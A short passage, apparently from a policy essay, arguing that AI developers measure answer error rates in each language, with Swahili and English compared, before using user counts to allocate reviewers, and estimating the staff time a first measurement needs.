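The number of users is a good guide only if the model is about equally reliable in every language. With the error rates in the example above, a million Swahili speakers would receive as many wrong answers as four million English speakers if everyone asked the same number of questions. A developer can't make that comparison until it has measured both rates. Tech Policy Press' *How Measurement Can Fix Content Moderation's Language Equity Gap* therefore recommends measuring the gap between languages first and using the results to guide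 spending.

A first measurement would take very little of a large developer's staff time. Sixty hours in each of 100 languages comes to 6,000 hours a year, or the work of three or four full-time people. Fluent speakers could do much of it, with local professionals checking the legal and medical answers. The 120 answers would cover only a few subjects, but the developer would at least know where errors were common. It could then use the number of users to decide where to send most of its remaining reviewers.
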